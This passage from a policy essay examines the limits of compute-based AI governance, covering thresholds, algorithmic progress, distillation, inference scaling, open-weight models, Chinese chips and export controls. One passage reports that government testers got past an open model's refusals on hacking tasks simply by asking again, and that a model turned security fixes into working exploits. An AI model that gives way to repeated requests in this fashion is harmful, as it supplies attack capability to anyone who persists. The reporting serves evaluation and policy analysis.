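| Intermediaries | Useful if every intermediary joins | Most direct remedy | No effect on lawful deliveries | Let local inspectors read contracts |
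| Clouds outside the rule | No effect on clouds that stay out | Work only through a supplier's contract | No effect | Most direct remedy abroad; US clouds need a US law |
| Split work | Most direct remedy | Reveal some hidden renters | No effect | Extend the register to foreign clouds |
| Smuggled chips | Little effect | Help stop suspicious buyers | Most direct remedy | Help customs officers and prosecutors |
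| Owned hardware | Useful only if owners must register | No effect | Show where the chips are, not their use | Could require owners to report |

A government that can adopt only some of these measures should choose according to what it wants to find. It should start with location checks if it wants to keep chips out of China, since smugglers may have supplied a third of China's AI compute. If it wants to find every frontier training run, it should start with the owners of large data centres, because a check on rentals could miss about half of the leading developers' compute even if no customer lied.

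## What compute controls miss even when the checks work

If regulators closed all of these gaps, compute providers would know who really owned their customers, chip smuggling would stop, and companies with their own data centres would report what they ran. The government would then know who had large amounts of computing power. That would control the risk only if dangerous abilities required that much computing power, and researchers disagree about how far this is true.

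### Compute as a stand-in for risk

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual case for governing AI through compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but compute has four properties that help a regulator. It is detectable, because a large cluster needs a building and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to deliver chips or cut a customer off. It is quantifiable in chips or FLOP, and its supply is concentrated in a few companies. Sastry and colleagues also expected better hardware and software to erode many compute controls over time.

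In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter. A threshold picks out the models that deserve a closer look, and further tests show which of them are dangerous. They don't think thresholds are enough by themselves. They want more research on combining thresholds with capability tests or user numbers, and on "effective compute", which adjusts the raw compute total for better algorithms.

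Hooker (2024), the best-known critic, calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM with only 4.5 percent as many weights. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with up to 13 billion weights rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

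Hooker also found ways around the thresholds. The 2023 executive order's lower limit covered only models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a developer could keep such data just under half of the total and face the general limit instead. The biological limit also looked arbitrary, since one protein model had exceeded it sixfold without appearing to pose a new kind of risk. None of the policies she examined explained why it set its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>.

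Better definitions could close some of these loopholes. The comparison between small and large models is also weaker than it looks, because BLOOM came out in 2022 and Aya 23 in 2024. The comparison shows that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but not that new dangers first appear in small models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a crude measure does little harm if it only triggers a duty to register, and may be the only workable one until governments can test models well.

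This defence deals with false alarms better than with misses. If the filter flags a harmless model, somebody wastes a few days on paperwork, but nobody tests a dangerous model that it lets through. Customer checks have the same weakness because the main proposals for data-centre KYC use a compute threshold to decide which customers to check, as Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes.

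Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that moves each year to a set percentile of newly released models, and would add a risk index based on several measures. A fixed threshold does cover more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. But a percentile is hard for a compute provider to apply, because when it signs a contract it cannot know how the customer's model will rank against unreleased models, so the regulator would have to use the previous year's figures. A percentile would also exempt a dangerous model if enough other models were larger.

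### The falling cost of training

Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, but estimates of how fast vary widely. The standard figure, from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, is about a threefold reduction each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with estimates of three- to fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers the rate from benchmark scores and training compute, gives about sixfold, with wide uncertainty. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold.

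The highest figures describe catching up, which means matching an ability another developer has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to catch up fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. Its author expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an interval of twofold to 200-fold.

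Suppose an ability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to reach today, and the compute needed falls threefold each year. After four years it would take 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A customer with 760 H100s, about the threshold in the November rule, could do that much computation in about 47 days at 40 percent utilisation. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the rent would be about $2.4 million, compared with $190 million for the original run.

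| Fall in compute needed each year | Compute needed after four years | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 47 days |
| 6-fold | 7.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 3 days |
| 10-fold | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 9 hours |
| 16-fold | 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 85 minutes |
| 60-fold | 7.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 26 seconds |

The last rows mainly show that a rate measured over two unusual years cannot simply continue for another four, since nobody should expect to train one of today's frontier models in 26 seconds. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the 60-fold figure depends largely on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much compute for what they could do that later models could match them with much less.

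Even the lower rates are uncertain. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks don't stay difficult long enough to show long-term trends. According to Epoch AI, published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and none fully accounts for improvements made after the main training run.

The rate may also depend on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trace 72 percent of the gains they measured (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which helps large runs much more than small ones. For a tiny run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a decade of progress might have cut the compute needed only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. If future advances follow this pattern, a customer with 760 chips will benefit less than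 the threefold calculation implies. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments above 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so they had to extrapolate a long way to the scale of modern models.

Better algorithms also help the largest developers, which is the basis of the strongest reply. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* spent on training compute:

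*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Here *f*<sub>h</sub> converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. *f*<sub>a</sub> converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. When either improves, a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect), so the developers with the most money move further ahead. These developers will usually be the first to encounter a new danger, so a government that watches them will learn of it before it spreads.

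By a rough calculation, a customer that can never rent more than 760 H100s would keep reaching new abilities, but would fall about seven months further behind the frontier every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. With a threefold yearly gain from better software, the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The customer gets only the threefold software gain each year, an increase that takes the frontier about five months.

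The value of that delay depends on the danger. If the leading developers' models can find security holes before weaker models can exploit them, software companies have time to fix the holes. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker so heavily that better models do little to help defenders, and a model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous three years behind the frontier.

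In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling AI through compute would probably be impossible. Barnett therefore proposes restricting some research on more efficient training, perhaps by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. This would be far more intrusive than checking a few hundred compute customers, and Barnett accepts it would be hard to enforce.

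Compute controls may slow some of this research even without such a restriction. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found, through a literature review and small experiments, that the largest algorithmic advances of the past took a lot of compute to develop and test. A developer with few chips would struggle to make the next such advance, but could still use it after someone else had published it.

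### Copying a stronger model

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can replace part of the compute a developer would otherwise need. The savings are largest on narrow tests. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a model with 32 billion weights trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3 percent for R1. On a harder set of science questions, it scored 62.1 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained the same way, scored 33.8 percent on the science questions.

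Copying a model by distillation takes little compute. About 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. At six operations per weight per token, training a model with 32 billion weights on that much text takes about 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or 43 minutes on 760 H100s. MiniMax, one of the three companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, may have collected as much as 100 billion tokens. Training on all of them would take about 18 hours on the same chips. These figures leave out the much larger amount of compute needed to train the student model before it starts to copy, but the student can be an open-weight model that someone else has already trained.

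Epoch AI thinks distillation could reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. It warns that the evidence is poor because the available examples measure savings in different ways. Smaller models lose knowledge, and distilled ones may do better on tests than in real work. A developer that wants a strong reasoning model will probably still have to do some large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

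Adding the saving from distillation to the yearly fall in training costs would count part of it twice, because some of the measured fall comes from better data, including text written by stronger models.

A compute provider has almost no chance of noticing distillation, because training a model on a stronger model's answers looks like any other short training job. The stronger model's developer is in a better position to stop it, so compute checks depend in this case on that developer checking its users. If those user checks fail, a restricted developer can get abilities it lacks the chips to develop itself.

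### Using more compute to run a model

A finished model often performs better when it gets more compute for each question. It can reason for longer, or write many answers from which software picks the best. None of this computation counts towards a training threshold. Hooker cites a 2023 estimate that some of these techniques bring gains of 5 to 20 times.

Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training thresholds could fail altogether, since someone could run a model below the threshold with enough compute to match models above it. One system he discusses kept improving as its inference compute grew 10,000-fold. Older models reach a limit much sooner. A model like GPT-4 might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase, and raising that limit takes researchers a lot of work.

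Lawmakers could also try to count the compute used to run a model, but the total would depend on each user. The same model might be below the threshold when it answers a schoolchild's question and above it when a company runs it for a week on one problem. Ord suggests keeping the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold for the main training run and adding a smaller one for other systems, though he still considers the problem serious.

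A limit on the number of chips deals with this better than a limit on training. Suppose a model takes one minute to answer a question on eight chips, and a user wants to give it 1,000 times as much compute. The user can rent 8,000 chips for a minute or keep the original eight for about 17 hours. A company that wants thousands of such answers a day needs a large cluster, which a provider can see, and the November rule counts the cluster's chips whatever they are running. But an attacker who needs only one good answer can use eight chips for 17 hours and stay far below any threshold.

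### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can use the model without training one like it. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte. They would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, about 2 percent of the November threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that adapting a model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training. For a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, 1 percent is about four days' work for 760 H100s.

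In 2026, several groups measured how far the best open-weight models were behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI compared general ability and, in *Open-weight models*, hacking as well.

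| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | The best available at each date | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. But the best closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026, and AISI does not claim that open models will match that jump as quickly. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

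The true lag may be longer, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, the four-month lag in general ability could be nearly eight.

The lag matters because people can use an open model without the safeguards of a closed one. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A long run on the simulated network cost about $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised price, compared with $85 for the closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. That $1,000 would rent eight H100s for less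 than two days, an order that no proposed check would examine closely.

A regulator can act before a developer publishes a model's weights. Frontier training still takes a large cluster, so a compute check can find the developer, and a law can require tests before release. Open models also lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders a few months to prepare for abilities they have already seen in closed models. But the open models that AISI tested came from Chinese developers, and an American law on publishing could not stop them. Compute controls can delay those developers only by limiting the chips they get.

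### Chips made in China

Chinese companies received about 2 million AI chips in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and its market share fell to 34 percent. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 percent. Alibaba's chip division had 7 percent and Cambricon had 5 percent. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

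Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said the company estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This doesn't match IDC's figures for the first half of the year, though Huawei may have been describing a later period or counting differently. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that nobody has independently verified the claim.

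Counting chips overstates China's supply, because chips differ so much in speed. Xu concedes that a single Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei's next one, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá* gives its speed as 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is about as fast as an H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, and less than half as fast as a B200. Even if every chip Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 had equalled an H100, they would have provided about a third of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

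A single Chinese developer could still get enough chips for a very large training run. Yeniçağ's *DeepSeek ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor* reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in one data centre. No American check would apply to this project. If each chip did half the work of an H100, the cluster could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 37 days at 40 percent utilisation. Connecting so many chips and keeping them busy is difficult, so the run could take much longer.

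China's factories are the main limit on Huawei's supply for now, which makes it less likely, at least for a few years, that data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia will escape American checks by switching to Huawei. Those factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Lupa.cz puts China's high-speed memory one or two generations behind. Huawei has no plans for large exports because it cannot meet demand at home.

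### Whether chip controls have slowed Chinese developers

One sign that controls have worked is the persistent gap between American and Chinese models. Since 2023, American developers have made every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Chinese models have trailed them by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Chinese developers also have much less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch AI names export controls as one reason the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

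Critics can answer that the gap has hardly grown after several years of controls. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with an estimated 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match, although the figure for o1 is speculative. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Lupa.cz argues that the controls have mainly pushed China to build its own industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly criticised the controls for cutting his company off from a huge market.

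Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. OpenRouter's ranking reflects price as well as ability, and most people who use Claude don't get it through OpenRouter. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen partly because of American policy, but also because Beijing has encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips. On the other side, American developers might have kept their lead without any controls, since they have more money and can pay researchers more. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

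The controls have also leaked. If smugglers supplied about a third of China's AI compute, the record so far shows the effect of a partial restriction, and perfect checks would have a larger effect. A developer that lost a third of its compute would need 1.5 times what it had left to recover. If the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the rate used earlier, that loss would by a rough estimate put the developer less than two months further behind. Losing three-quarters would put it about six months further behind.

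These delays are modest for such large losses, but each happens only once. A developer whose compute stopped growing would lose about seven more months every year. Perfect customer checks could remove the smuggled and rented chips once, but could not stop a Chinese developer's compute from growing if Chinese factories kept increasing their output. The long-term effect of the controls therefore depends more on how quickly those factories can expand than on how well sellers and cloud companies check their customers.
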